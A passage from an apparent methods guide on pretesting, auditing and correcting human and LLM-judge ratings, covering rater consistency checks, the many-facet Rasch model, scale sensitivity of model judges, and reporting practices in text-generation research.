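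**A randomized comparison** of two versions is the only one of these tests that shows whether a revision helped. It needs many judgments because the improvements are usually small. Suppose a lawyer has decided which of two answers is better in each of many pairs, and raters using the old wording choose correctly 70% of the time. If the new wording raises that to 80%, a project needs about 290 judgments per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Detecting a rise to 75% takes about 1,250. In practice a project needs more, because judgments by the same rater are not independent.

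According to Presser and colleagues, Tourangeau argues that comparing two versions that differ in several ways shows which version is better but not which change mattered. To separate the effects of two changes, such as a new definition and new labels, a designer can test all four combinations, much as the tweet-labeling experiment compared five versions of its task.

### A test plan for the tenant's question

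The draft reads: "How helpful is this answer? A helpful answer gives correct steps that the tenant can take to get the deposit back." The scale has five labeled points, from "not at all helpful" to "extremely helpful". After an expert review, the team interviews three groups of eight people, revising the draft after each of the first two groups.

Each person scores four answers that the team has written for the purpose:

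- clear and correct
- well written, but with the wrong deadline
- correct but curt
- warm and polite, with no steps to take

The scores alone give some evidence. A rater who scores the polite answer above the curt one is probably judging tone, even if she says otherwise. Each rater thinks aloud throughout, and after she scores the second answer, the interviewer asks the probes below, two for each of the four steps of answering.

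| Step | Probe | Reply that shows a fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting | "In your own words, what are you judging?" | "Whether it's friendly and thorough" | State in the question that tone and length don't count |
| Interpreting | "What would make a step 'correct'?" | "If it sounds sensible" | Write "lawful where the tenant lives" |
| Recalling | "What did you know, or look up, about the deadline?" | "Nothing, I assumed it was right" | Show the legal deadline beside the answer, or use raters who know the law |
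| Recalling | "Which parts of the answer did you have in mind?" | She mentions only the opening | Have raters mark the steps in the answer before scoring |
| Judging | "What counted most, for and against?" | "The letter is so good that I ignored the deadline" | Ask about accuracy separately, or say how far a legal error limits the score |
| Judging | "Were you comparing it with anything?" | "The last one, which was dreadful" | Show a few reference answers first and randomize the order |
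| Choosing a point | "How did you decide between that point and the next one up?" | "I never give the top score" | Describe what an answer needs for each point |
| Choosing a point | "Was there an answer you wanted to give but couldn't?" | "I wanted to say I don't know" | Add "I can't judge this" |

At the detection rate used above, 24 interviews have a 92% chance of revealing a misreading shared by 20% of raters, and a 71% chance for one shared by 10%. Those figures assume that the wording that causes the misreading was there from the start. Only eight interviews remain to catch a problem introduced by the second revision, so the team should avoid large changes at that stage. If the last round still leads to a substantial rewrite, the new version needs another round. A pilot with 20 new raters then checks timing and the use of "I can't judge this".

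### Revising guidelines in rounds

Longer guidelines usually improve through a similar cycle. Several raters independently score the same batch of answers, discuss their disagreements, and add rules or examples to the guidelines. They repeat this with a new batch until agreement stops rising.

The feedback projects described earlier mostly made such changes after collection had begun. InstructGPT's developers replaced a vague question about harm with narrower ones, and HelpSteer2's developers clarified edge cases with their vendor. A project that revises late must discard its earlier ratings, pay to collect them again, or mix answers to two different questions. The 2026 revision of error span annotation came closer to a proper pretest, because Zouhar and colleagues compared the new guidelines and scale with the old ones on the same translations. The gap between raters' scores shrank, which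 shows better agreement but not necessarily greater accuracy.

Revising the rating guide to increase agreement can make the pooled ratings less accurate. Suppose three raters judge whether answers to a tenant's question are legally sound, and each is right 75% of the time. If their errors are independent, any two of them agree on about 63% of answers, and the majority is right on 84%. Researchers then add a rule to the guide that any answer citing a statute counts as sound. All three raters now make the same judgments, and each is still right 75% of the time. Agreement has risen to 100%, but the majority's accuracy has fallen to 75% because the raters no longer make different mistakes that can cancel out. The model judges in *Agreement Without Alignment* showed a similar pattern on one dataset.

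A new rule in the rating guide can remove a misunderstanding without introducing a shortcut, and a project can check whether it has. Before revising the guide, the project can have a lawyer judge 100 answers and keep those judgments out of the raters' discussions. If raters agree more with each other after a revision but no more with the lawyer, the new rule has probably taught them a shared habit. The project can also give the finished guide to raters who took no part in the discussions. If they agree with each other much less than the original group did, the original raters were relying on understandings that the guide doesn't state.

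The objection is harder to answer for helpfulness, because there is no lawyer's answer to compare the ratings with. Interviews help by showing why raters disagree. If one of them failed to notice that the deadline was wrong, a clearer instruction should help. But if they disagree about whether to threaten the landlord, a rule would only hide the disagreement. The designer should write such a rule only if the project has decided which approach it wants the model to learn.

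## Checking the ratings after collection

Raters who understood the question in testing can still skim, tire or lose interest during the real work. Checks on the finished data can catch many of these problems, but most of the checks must be planned before collection. The project has to assign AI answers to raters at random, have several raters score some of the same answers, and show each rater a few answers twice.

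### Scores and times for each rater

The easiest check is to count how often each rater used each scale point. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), a study of narration that describes video for blind viewers, the rater for Italian never used the top of the five-point scale, even for descriptions that people had written. Repeated items would not have revealed this, because the rater's own scores were fairly consistent (a kappa of 0.72).

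If answers were assigned to raters at random, the raters' average scores should be close. With 200 answers each and a standard deviation of one point, two raters' averages will rarely differ by more than 0.2 points by chance, so a gap of half a point means they use the scale differently or disagree about what makes an answer good.

Rating times are most informative when compared with answer length. A rater who spends 20 seconds on both 100-word and 600-word answers probably isn't reading the long ones. Ghafouri and colleagues advise flagging unusually fast judgments for review, which is safer than deleting them automatically.

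### Repeated items and known answers

Repeated items show how much a rater's own judgment varies. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. This rate was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, that difference could be chance. The researchers tested their models only on the strong preferences.

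Raters may score consistently over time and still disagree with each other. The raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) judged how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw some pairs again much later, in reversed order, no score moved by more than one point. Yet agreement between raters on similarity of meaning was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33.

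Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That is enough to catch people who guess but not to rank the rest. If a project dropped anyone who made the same choice on 12 or fewer of 20 repeated pairs, it would catch 87% of people who guess and wrongly drop 3% of raters who repeat their choices 80% of the time. But if ordinary raters repeat their choices only 68% of the time, as those ten people did, it would drop 29% of them.

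Items with known answers test attention or knowledge, and a project should treat the two separately. A recipe offered as the answer to the tenant's question tests attention, since anyone who rates it "very helpful" wasn't reading. A fluent answer with the wrong deadline tests knowledge. A rater who misses the error may be careful but not know landlord law, so the project could discard her accuracy scores and keep her clarity scores.

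### Order effects and drift

One item can affect the score of the next. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested this on online workers' judgments. They predicted each score from the item's quality, estimated by experts or by the average of many workers, and from the same worker's previous score. If the previous item had no influence, its score would not improve the prediction.

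In two tasks with only two possible answers, careful workers were less likely to give the same answer twice in a row, perhaps because they expected the answers to alternate. When workers scored translations on a 100-point slider, by contrast, a higher score tended to be followed by a higher one. When the previous score was one standard deviation higher, the next was 0.03 standard deviations higher for reliable workers and 0.19 higher for workers who had failed the quality checks. Among reliable workers, the effect shrank from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item batch to 0.015 in the last, which looks more like people getting used to the scale than getting tired.

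The size of the effect is uncertain. Translations that followed a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations above those that followed a low-scoring one, but the figure of 0.03 implies a gap of only about 0.07. The first comparison doesn't account for real differences between the translations. The 0.07 estimate probably understates the effect, because it relies on a measure of quality averaged over workers who all saw the translations in the same order.

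That shared order also explains why averaging 15 workers' scores only reduced the gap from 0.18 to 0.12. If each rater gets a separate random order, the effects differ between raters and averaging removes them. Mathur and colleagues expect little harm to the average scores of whole translation systems, because the systems appear in random order. But the bias stays in the scores of individual translations, and a reward model learns from those scores.

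Question order can also affect ratings. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Beck and others found that raters labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, and 39.3% when it came after the question about offensive language. The rate for offensive language hardly changed (33.8% when asked first and 35.4% when asked second).

Drift is a slower change over a session or over weeks, such as the decline in flagged tweets that Beck and others found. When items come in random order, a rater's average should stay flat. A falling average could mean she is tired, has become stricter or has learned to spot errors. Known-answer items spread through the session help distinguish these causes, because a rater who is learning gets more of them right over time and a tired one gets fewer.

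### Correcting for strictness

The usual way to estimate how strict each rater is, from answers that several of them have scored, is the many-facet Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. A "facet" is anything that influences the score, such as the answer or the rater. The model says:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \rho - \tau_k$$

$P_k$ is the chance that the rater gives the score $k$, $\theta$ is the quality of the answer, $\rho$ is the rater's strictness and $\tau_k$ is the threshold for moving up from $k-1$ to $k$. Raising strictness by one unit has the same effect as lowering quality by one unit. If raters score several qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, the model has another term for how hard it is to score well on each.

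Suppose the thresholds on a five-point scale are −3, −1, 1 and 3. A strict rater ($\rho = 1.5$) scores answer A, and a lenient rater ($\rho = -1.5$) scores answer B.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Score given | 3 | 4 |
| Quality minus strictness that fits the score | 0 | 2.0 |
| Estimated quality | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected score from an average rater | 3.7 | 3.2 |

B has the higher score, but A has the higher estimated quality. This reversal is weak evidence about the two answers. The model removes the bias from rater strictness, but each estimate still has a standard error of about 1.4 because it rests on a single score.

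Subtracting each rater's average would give nearly the same result here. It works less well near the ends of the scale, where its limits narrow the gap between strict and lenient raters. For an excellent answer ($\theta = 3$), the model predicts a 3.7 from the strict rater and a 4.8 from the lenient one. That gap is 1.1 points, compared with 1.5 for a middling answer, so subtracting the usual gap would overcorrect.

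If two groups of raters never score the same answers, a model that estimates rater strictness can't be used to determine whether one group is stricter or was given worse answers. The model also assumes that strictness stays constant, which is false if raters become stricter or more lenient over time.

### Does the correction change rankings?

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the model to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected for an earlier summarization study. Fifteen raters scored news summaries from 19 sources, including human writers, on four seven-point scales. Most raters used the low scores sparingly. Three raters were clearly stricter than the rest, and one of them, Rater 10, also stayed near the middle of the scale.

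T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on example summaries, had the highest raw average of the AI systems. Another system trained on example summaries came second, and one trained on human feedback came third. After the correction, two systems trained on human feedback ranked above all the others, and above the human-written summaries.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, who call their work a proof of concept, conclude that some systems had looked strong because lenient raters scored them. But most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they judged, so a strict rater should have lowered every system about equally. Their result may owe more to how they fitted the model. They ran it separately for each system because a version that included the system as a facet could not be estimated. Separate runs can set different zero points, which would make scores for different systems impossible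 to compare. A simpler test would compare two systems using only articles for which the same rater scored both.

The model is easier to justify as a diagnostic. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted it to eight people's ratings of 1,600 news summaries and compared each score with the model's prediction. The typical error was still about 0.9 points on a five-point scale, so differences in rater strictness did not explain most of the scatter. Large errors were more common for coherence than for relevance. They can come from a careless rater, an ambiguous summary or a real difference of opinion, so a large error is a reason to check a rating but not enough reason to delete it.

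### Treating scores as evenly spaced

Averaging scores treats every step as the same size, which is often harmless. If one assistant has at least as large a share of its answers at or above every scale point as another, it comes out ahead whatever the size of the steps. The conclusion can change when neither has that advantage:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
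| Assistant A | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 0% | 3.6 |
| Assistant B | 20% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 50% | 3.9 |

B has the higher average, but A is better if the step from 1 to 2 is more than two and a half times as large as the other steps. A step that large is plausible if a 1 means an answer that could cost the tenant her deposit.

Ordinal models, such as the Rasch model, use only the order of the scale points and estimate the thresholds between them from the data. They are most likely to change a conclusion when scores pile up at one end. Suppose a new version of an assistant improves by 1.5 units on two kinds of request. With the thresholds from the earlier example, the expected score rises from 3.0 to 3.7 where its answers were middling, and from 4.4 to 4.8 where they were already excellent. Someone comparing averages would conclude that the new version had helped much less with the second kind.

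In the summarization data, one of the systems trained on human feedback rose from third place to second under an ordinal model without rater terms. The change is small, and each system again had its own fit. An ordinal model also wouldn't settle the choice between assistants A and B, because it estimates the spacing between scale points from how raters use them, not from how much a bad answer harms the tenant. A developer should therefore report the share of 1s alongside any average.

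The estimated thresholds can also show that raters don't use some points as intended. Each threshold should be higher than the one before it. Otherwise, some scale point is never the most likely choice, however good or bad the item. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people rated on ten questions about hatefulness. To get a scale that worked properly from the human ratings, they merged scale points on eight of the ten questions. Four questions that began with five points, including those on violence and genocide, ended up with two.

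### Should a project drop inconsistent raters?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings don't express a preference at all. They looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM and in PluriHarms, where people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harm. They paired similar prompts rated by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

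Both figures overstate how unstable the raters were. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical responses. In the other 71, people may have scored a better response higher. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of them differed in harm. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of people gave scores more than 15 points apart, and 17% gave scores more than 30 apart. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

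They then sorted 44 PRISM cases, in which someone had scored the same response from the same model differently, into four categories.

| Category | What it means | Example | Cases | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to give a score | A routine greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about a celebrity as a role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question |
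| Measurement artifact | The score reflects confusion or inattention | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the question or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, perhaps an unsettled one | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it |

The researchers sorted the cases by their own view of the content, without evidence of what the raters were thinking. They chose "non-attitude" when they couldn't imagine a preference that would explain the scores, so all 18 greetings and similar exchanges unsurprisingly ended up there. But the greeting's scores could also reflect comparison, because PRISM participants saw several responses together. The same greeting could get 100 next to weak responses and 10 next to one the rater preferred. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only inconsistent cases,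 so the table doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

According to the summary of Ghafouri and colleagues' paper, removing the inconsistent PluriHarms raters reversed the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by over 13 points. The detailed results support smaller numbers. The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half as much. For the labels, they repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed 17 labels, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11. These 28 changes would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If that is how they got the figure, dropping the inconsistent raters reversed about 11% of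 labels. Labels for prompts near the cut-off would also flip if a project dropped half the raters at random, so random removal is the right comparison.

This analysis also measures inconsistency in a questionable way. It divides the variance of a person's scores for different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, by the variance of the same number of scores drawn at random from all their scores. Someone who gives every privacy prompt a 90 therefore counts as perfectly consistent. Giving a low harm score to a question about how a school records grades and a high one to a request for pupils' personal details raises the measured inconsistency, even though Ghafouri and colleagues' own test of wording treats the request for personal details as more harmful.

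More consistent raters also gave higher harm scores (inconsistency and average harm rating correlated at −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that unstable judgments bias the data toward permissiveness. But the permissive raters may be drawing finer distinctions, in which case filtering out inconsistent raters would remove a real point of view and make the labels stricter.

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with wording and content. They argue that a better statistical model of noise wouldn't be enough, because it would treat someone with no preference like someone whose preference depends on the wording. Demographic, political and psychological characteristics predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so filtering probably wouldn't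 exclude a particular group. That only partly answers the worry about unusual views, because people who are relaxed about harm may have nothing else in common. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering produces better reward models.

A rater's consistency doesn't prove that their ratings are valid, since they can repeat the same bias every time. Before dropping flagged raters, a project can check how they did on items with known answers. If they caught known errors, such as a wrong deadline, as often as everyone else, carelessness probably doesn't explain their other scores. The project should also set its exclusion rule before seeing which system the exclusions favor, and report the results with and without the excluded raters.

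## Using a language model as the rater

Human ratings are slow to collect, and a project has to recruit, train, pay and check its raters. A model judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of human raters. It needs only a prompt and can rate thousands of answers in an hour. It can also assess qualities such as tone and completeness, which older automatic measures miss because they mostly count words shared with a reference text. Developers use model judges to compare systems and to label training data.

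*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of papers on text generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a model judge validated it against human judgments. Validation need not cost much. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had 10 or 15 people rate each of 1,200 sentences. At 50 sentences per ten-minute session and about £10 an hour, that comes to roughly £500 before fees, though long answers would cost many times more to rate.

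Designers also can't assume that findings about people apply to models. People fit a judgment to a scale, while a model generates a number the way it generates any other text, so its tendencies with numbers come from its training. But models are easier to experiment on. A model keeps no memory between separate requests, so researchers can have it score one answer on ten scales, each in its own request, without earlier scores influencing later ones.

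### Sixteen scales for the same text

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models score the political leaning of 1,700 news sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. They used 16 scales, which covered every combination of three choices:

- whole numbers only, or decimals allowed
- 3, 5, 11 or 21 points
- signed numbers centered on 0 (such as −2 to +2), or no negative numbers (such as 1 to 5)

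To compare scales, they converted every score to a position between 0 and 1:

$$z = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest point}}{\text{highest point} - \text{lowest point}}$$

Suppose a model gives the answer to the tenant a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 and a 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. These ratings are 0.75 and 0.60 of the way up their scales, a difference of 0.15. Numerical sensitivity is the average size of this difference across texts. For semantic sensitivity, Jo and colleagues divided the range into equal thirds (low, middle and high) and counted the texts that moved from one third to another, as the tenant's answer would from high to middle. They compared only scales that differed in one of the three choices, which gave 40 pairs.

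| What changed | Average shift in position | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers or decimals | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Signed or unsigned | 0.085 | 20.3% |

Rounding explains some of this. On three-point scales, the shift between decimals and whole numbers was 0.146, and rounding would produce an average shift of 0.125 if the model's underlying scores were spread evenly. On 21-point scales, the shift was 0.078, but rounding would account for only about 0.01. Jo and colleagues don't report how far scores move when a model rates the same text twice on the same scale, so some of the shift may be random variation.

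Changing the scale moved 8–10% of film reviews to another category, 13–15% of news sentences and 29–40% of comments rated for toxicity. Toxicity was the only unipolar quality, and signed scales distorted its ratings most. When decimals were allowed, models put 47–52% of comments in the high category on signed scales and 12–22% on unsigned ones. This is probably because models took 0 to mean "not toxic", even though the prompt gave that meaning to the lowest number. On a scale from −2 to +2, a harmless comment would then score 0, the midpoint, and a mildly toxic one +1, three-quarters of the way up. Negative numbers change people's answers for a similar reason.

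Scoring guides made almost no difference to the model's sensitivity to the scale, changing it by less than 0.007. In half of the runs, the prompt broke the quality being rated into parts, such as insults, threats and profanity, and told the model to score each part before giving an overall score. More reasoning helped a little, lowering the share of texts that changed category by at most 2.6 percentage points on average.

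### Agreement with people on three ranges

Stable scores can still be wrong, so a designer also needs to know which scale makes a model's scores agree best with people's. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The table shows how well the students' average score agreed with the models' average.

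| Scale | Agreement between people and models (ICC) | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that 0–5 is the best scale overall, but the evidence for this is weak. With 150 items, an ICC of 0.85 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.05, so 0–5 and 0–100 are practically tied. The disadvantage of 0–10 is larger, but there is no obvious reason why a scale between the other two should do worst. Raters could also use fractions on every scale, so they could give 3.5 out of 5 as well as 7 out of 10. The experiment therefore compared ranges of numbers and doesn't show how many points a scale should have.

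The best scale also differed between benchmarks. The 0–5 scale did best on four of the six, 0–100 on a test of sentence similarity, and 0–10 on MT-Bench, whose open-ended chat questions are the closest to the tenant's question. But 25 items are far too few to rank the scales. On MT-Bench the ICC was 0.570 for the 0–10 scale and 0.517 and 0.470 for the other two, each with a margin of about ±0.3.

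Despite those low figures, the average gap between people's and models' ratings on the 0–5 scale was smaller for MT-Bench's chat answers (8.5% of the scale) than for any other benchmark. Most of the chat answers were probably about equally good, which lowers the ICC. Pooling all six benchmarks raises the ICC by mixing very different items. A team that wants to know how well a model judges answers to tenants should calculate agreement on those answers alone.

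### Prompts, models and the layout of the task

Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested every combination of ten newer models, four scales and three levels of prompt detail, which gave 120 judges each for sentiment and toxicity. On average, a judge's mean score differed from the human mean by 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity, after conversion to a 1–7 scale. Errors on individual sentences were larger, at 0.37 and 0.61 points, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in a mean.

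The scale from −3 to 3 again inflated toxicity ratings, by 0.31 points on average. No model was consistently the best. GLM-5.3 agreed most closely with people in four of the twelve combinations of scale and prompt for toxicity, but came ninth out of ten in two others. A team that tested its judges with a single prompt and scale could therefore choose the wrong judge. Averaging three judges built on different models reduced the deviation from human ratings by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment.

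They also had judges decide whether answers to 600 difficult questions matched the correct answer. The judges were 96.5% accurate on average, although the researchers determined most of the true labels by majority vote among the same judges. With the shortest prompt, 81% of errors were wrong answers that the judge accepted, compared with 52% with the longest.

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, varied the layout of the task instead of the scale. They used the 3,000 tweets from *Annotation Sensitivity* so they could compare models with people. Seven models labeled each tweet for offensive language and hate speech three times under each of 12 task designs. The designs differed in whether the model answered the two questions together or separately, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence.

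When a model repeated the same design, its labels agreed almost perfectly across runs (a median kappa of 0.91). Changing the design lowered agreement to 0.76, and agreement with the majority of human raters was 0.54. The share of tweets labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across combinations of model and design. With 3,000 tweets, the standard margin of error for the offensive language estimate would be ±1.5 percentage points. Including the variation from runs, designs and models widened it to ±12.8 points.

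Reiter and colleagues call this extra variation instrument uncertainty. Collecting more tweets doesn't reduce it, and the models' stated confidence didn't reveal it. That confidence was a far better predictor of whether a model would repeat its label than of whether people agreed with the label. Asking models for their confidence also raised the share of tweets they labeled offensive by 2.3 percentage points.

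### Where the experiments agree and conflict

In all four experiments, models gave different scores or labels when the setup changed. Reiter and colleagues also repeated each setup and found that randomness explained only a small part of the differences. The differences tended to be larger for more subjective tasks. Signed scales raised toxicity scores in both experiments that included them.

Switching models can change the scores a great deal without making them any less sensitive to the scale, which is why the experiments seem to disagree about how much the choice of model matters. Jo and colleagues measured how far each model's scores move when the scale changes. This sensitivity was similar for all five models, and the choice of model explained less than 3% of its variation. Vaugrante and Hagendorff, like Reiter and colleagues, measured how far one model's scores lie from another's, and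 found that model choice had some of the largest effects.

The disagreement about detailed prompts is harder to resolve. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longest prompt cut the average error on toxicity from 0.68 to 0.50 points, mostly by correcting the problem with the signed scale. It explained the scale's numbers and gave scored examples, chosen from sentences that people had rated consistently. Jo and colleagues' guide described the parts of toxicity but contained no scored examples. A plausible explanation is that models need to learn how people use the numbers, which a longer definition of the quality doesn't teach them. Nobody has tested the two kinds of guidance against each other. Despite their toxicity result, Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend short prompts in general, which suits sentiment better than a subjective quality such as helpfulness.

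Their advice on the scale also differs from Li and colleagues'. The judges' errors were smaller on the 0–1 and 0–100 scales than on the two seven-point scales (0.44 against 0.55 points). Part of the gap arose because the judges could give only whole numbers on the seven-point scales, while the human score was an average. Even a perfect judge who rounds to whole points misses such an average by about 0.25 points. Li and colleagues allowed fractions, so their 0–5 scale avoided this rounding error. Together, the results support using a short range on which the judge can give fractional scores.

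None of the four experiments trained a model on the scores, and three used only short texts. It is still unknown how much changing the scale affects a reward model trained on judgments of long answers.

### Scores that bunch on a few values

A model may not use decimals even when the scale allows them. Jo and colleagues found that scores concentrated on the midpoint and on whole numbers. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports similar "heaped" scores, whose distribution matched neither the reference scores nor those of other models. People round similarly on long scales, and in both cases the bunching creates ties and hides differences between texts.

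A model's internal probabilities can recover some of the lost detail. Before a model produces a number, it assigns a probability to each possible one. Instead of keeping only the number it produces, researchers can average all the scale points, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k k \cdot P(k)$$

Suppose a model scores two answers to the tenant from 1 to 5, with these probabilities:

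| | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely score | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.7 |
| Answer B | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.3 |

Both texts have the same most likely score, but the weighted average shows that B is probably better. In the 2025 experiments, scoring texts one at a time worked as well as or better than comparing pairs only after this correction. That result applies to models given instructions in the prompt, without extra training for the task.

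The method requires access to the probabilities, which not every provider offers. It may also be less informative when a model reasons at length before answering, because the reasoning often determines the score before the model states it. A team can instead run the judge several times and average the scores, which approximates the same figure but costs more.

### Do models answer like survey respondents?

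Survey researchers detect careless answers by shuffling the options or reversing the question. Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, applied such checks to three sizes of the Llama 3.1 model. The models sorted 816 biomedical papers by whether their main contribution was a hypothesis, a technical advance or a new finding. Changing the order or positions of the options, or asking what the main contribution was *not*, altered 5–25% of the labels, and larger models were more stable. Randomness can't explain many of the altered labels, because Li had set the models to give nearly the same output every time.

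These results show that models are sensitive to the order of options, as people are. They don't establish that models acquiesce, because the reversed question also replaced each option with a pair, such as "new method or new theory", which made it harder as well as negatively worded.

A direct test of acquiescence would ask a model, in separate requests, whether it agrees or disagrees with "This answer is helpful" and with "This answer is unhelpful". Researchers could then count the answers for which the model agrees with both statements, whereas with people they usually have to infer acquiescence by comparing two randomly assigned groups.

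Other effects differ between models and people. When raters judged offensive language and hate speech together instead of separately, people labeled 6.0 percentage points fewer tweets as offensive, while models labeled 2.7 points more. The share of tweets given each label also varied more across task designs for models than for people, 1.4 times as much for offensive language and 1.9 times as much for hate speech, excluding the designs that asked for confidence. The designs weren't identical, so the exact ratios mean little, but pretesting a question on people doesn't show how a model will respond to it.

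Even when models and people show the same pattern, the causes probably differ. A model doesn't get tired or bored and isn't paid per item, so reminding it that the task matters is less likely to help than randomizing the order of the options. Model judges also have their own biases. Li, Zhao and colleagues list studies in which judges favored longer responses, later options in a list, and text the same model wrote.

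Models can also miss things that shaped a person's rating. In *The signal is the ceiling*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) had GPT models read about 10,000 baseball fans' comments on a game and predict each fan's own rating from 0 to 10. GPT 4.1 came within one point 67% of the time. In their earlier analysis, 86% of the large errors were underestimates, mostly because fans complained about queues or parking but had enjoyed the day. Telling the model not to over-penalize isolated complaints raised the share of predictions within one point only to 69%, and a newer model did no better. A model that estimates users' satisfaction from their messages could likewise underrate the satisfaction of a tenant who complains about a long letter even though it got her deposit back.

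### Choosing and checking a scale for a model judge

The experiments don't support a single best scale, so a team has to test a few on its own material. For the tenant's question, it could proceed as follows:

1. **Draft the scale.** Ask "How helpful is this answer?" with labeled points from 0 ("not at all helpful") to 5, allow halves, and avoid negative numbers. Give an example answer with its score for several of the points.
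2. **Collect human scores.** Have three people rate each of about 200 real answers, including plenty of mediocre ones, and have a lawyer check the deadlines. At two minutes per rating, this takes about 20 hours of the raters' time.
3. **Run the alternatives.** Try the draft and two other reasonable scales, such as 1–7 and 0–100, with three models from different developers. Use each combination twice on every answer, and show the model one answer at a time.
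4. **Separate randomness from the effect of the scale.** Convert the scores to positions between 0 and 1, and measure how far they move between two runs on the same scale. If switching scales moves them no further, the choice of scale matters little.
5. **Look at the distribution.** If most scores fall on one or two values, use the weighted average, average several runs, or switch to comparisons.
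6. **Check the order of the options.** List the scale points in reverse and see whether the scores change. If the judge compares two answers, swap them and count how often the winner changes.
7. **Choose by purpose.** For training data, count how often the judge puts two answers to the same request in the same order as people do. For evaluation, measure how far its average score for each system lies from the human average.

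Three scales and three models make nine combinations, and the best result among nine on a given set of answers is partly luck. The team should choose a combination using half of the answers and measure its accuracy on the other half. It can then average the ratings of two or three judges, provided the models don't share an error such as accepting any answer that sounds confident. The lawyer's checks can reveal a shared error, which comparing the models with each other would miss because they would agree.

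Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. If the team keeps the 200 answers and their human scores, it can repeat the comparison whenever the judge or its prompt changes.

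## Reporting the method, and what audits of text-generation research found

A team can repeat its own comparison only if it recorded what its raters saw and did. Outsiders usually have only the published paper to work from. To find out how much these papers report, researchers audit a set of them by checking each one against the same list of questions (how many raters, which scale, what instructions) and counting the answers. Most audits of rating tasks cover natural language generation, the field that builds and tests programs that write text.

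### Scales and names in the early audits

*The use of rating and Likert scales in natural language generation human evaluation tasks* (Amidei and others, 2019) reviewed 135 papers from ten years of specialist conferences and found several departures from good practice. Strictly, a Likert scale combines answers to a set of agree/disagree statements into a total, but many people use the term for any row of numbered points. A paper that reports "Likert ratings" might therefore have used a five-point question about helpfulness or a seven-point agreement statement, which produce data of different quality.

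Papers also use unclear names for the qualities that raters judge. Howcroft and others (2020) examined 165 papers for *Twenty years of confusion in human evaluation* and found more than 200 terms for these qualities. Some are synonyms, and the same term can cover different things. In one study, "fluency" covered two questions, one about grammar and one about readability. A reader who knows only that a system scored 5.2 for fluency can't tell which question the score is for.

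*Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (2021), an audit of papers on generating text such as poems and stories, found that the typical method was a five-point scale. It judged that none of the papers quite matched the rigor expected in other sciences. According to *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024), van der Lee and others (2021) found that the use of automatic metrics grew by almost 25% between 2016 and 2019, and that almost half the papers used only those metrics, with no human raters.

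### Trying to repeat published evaluations

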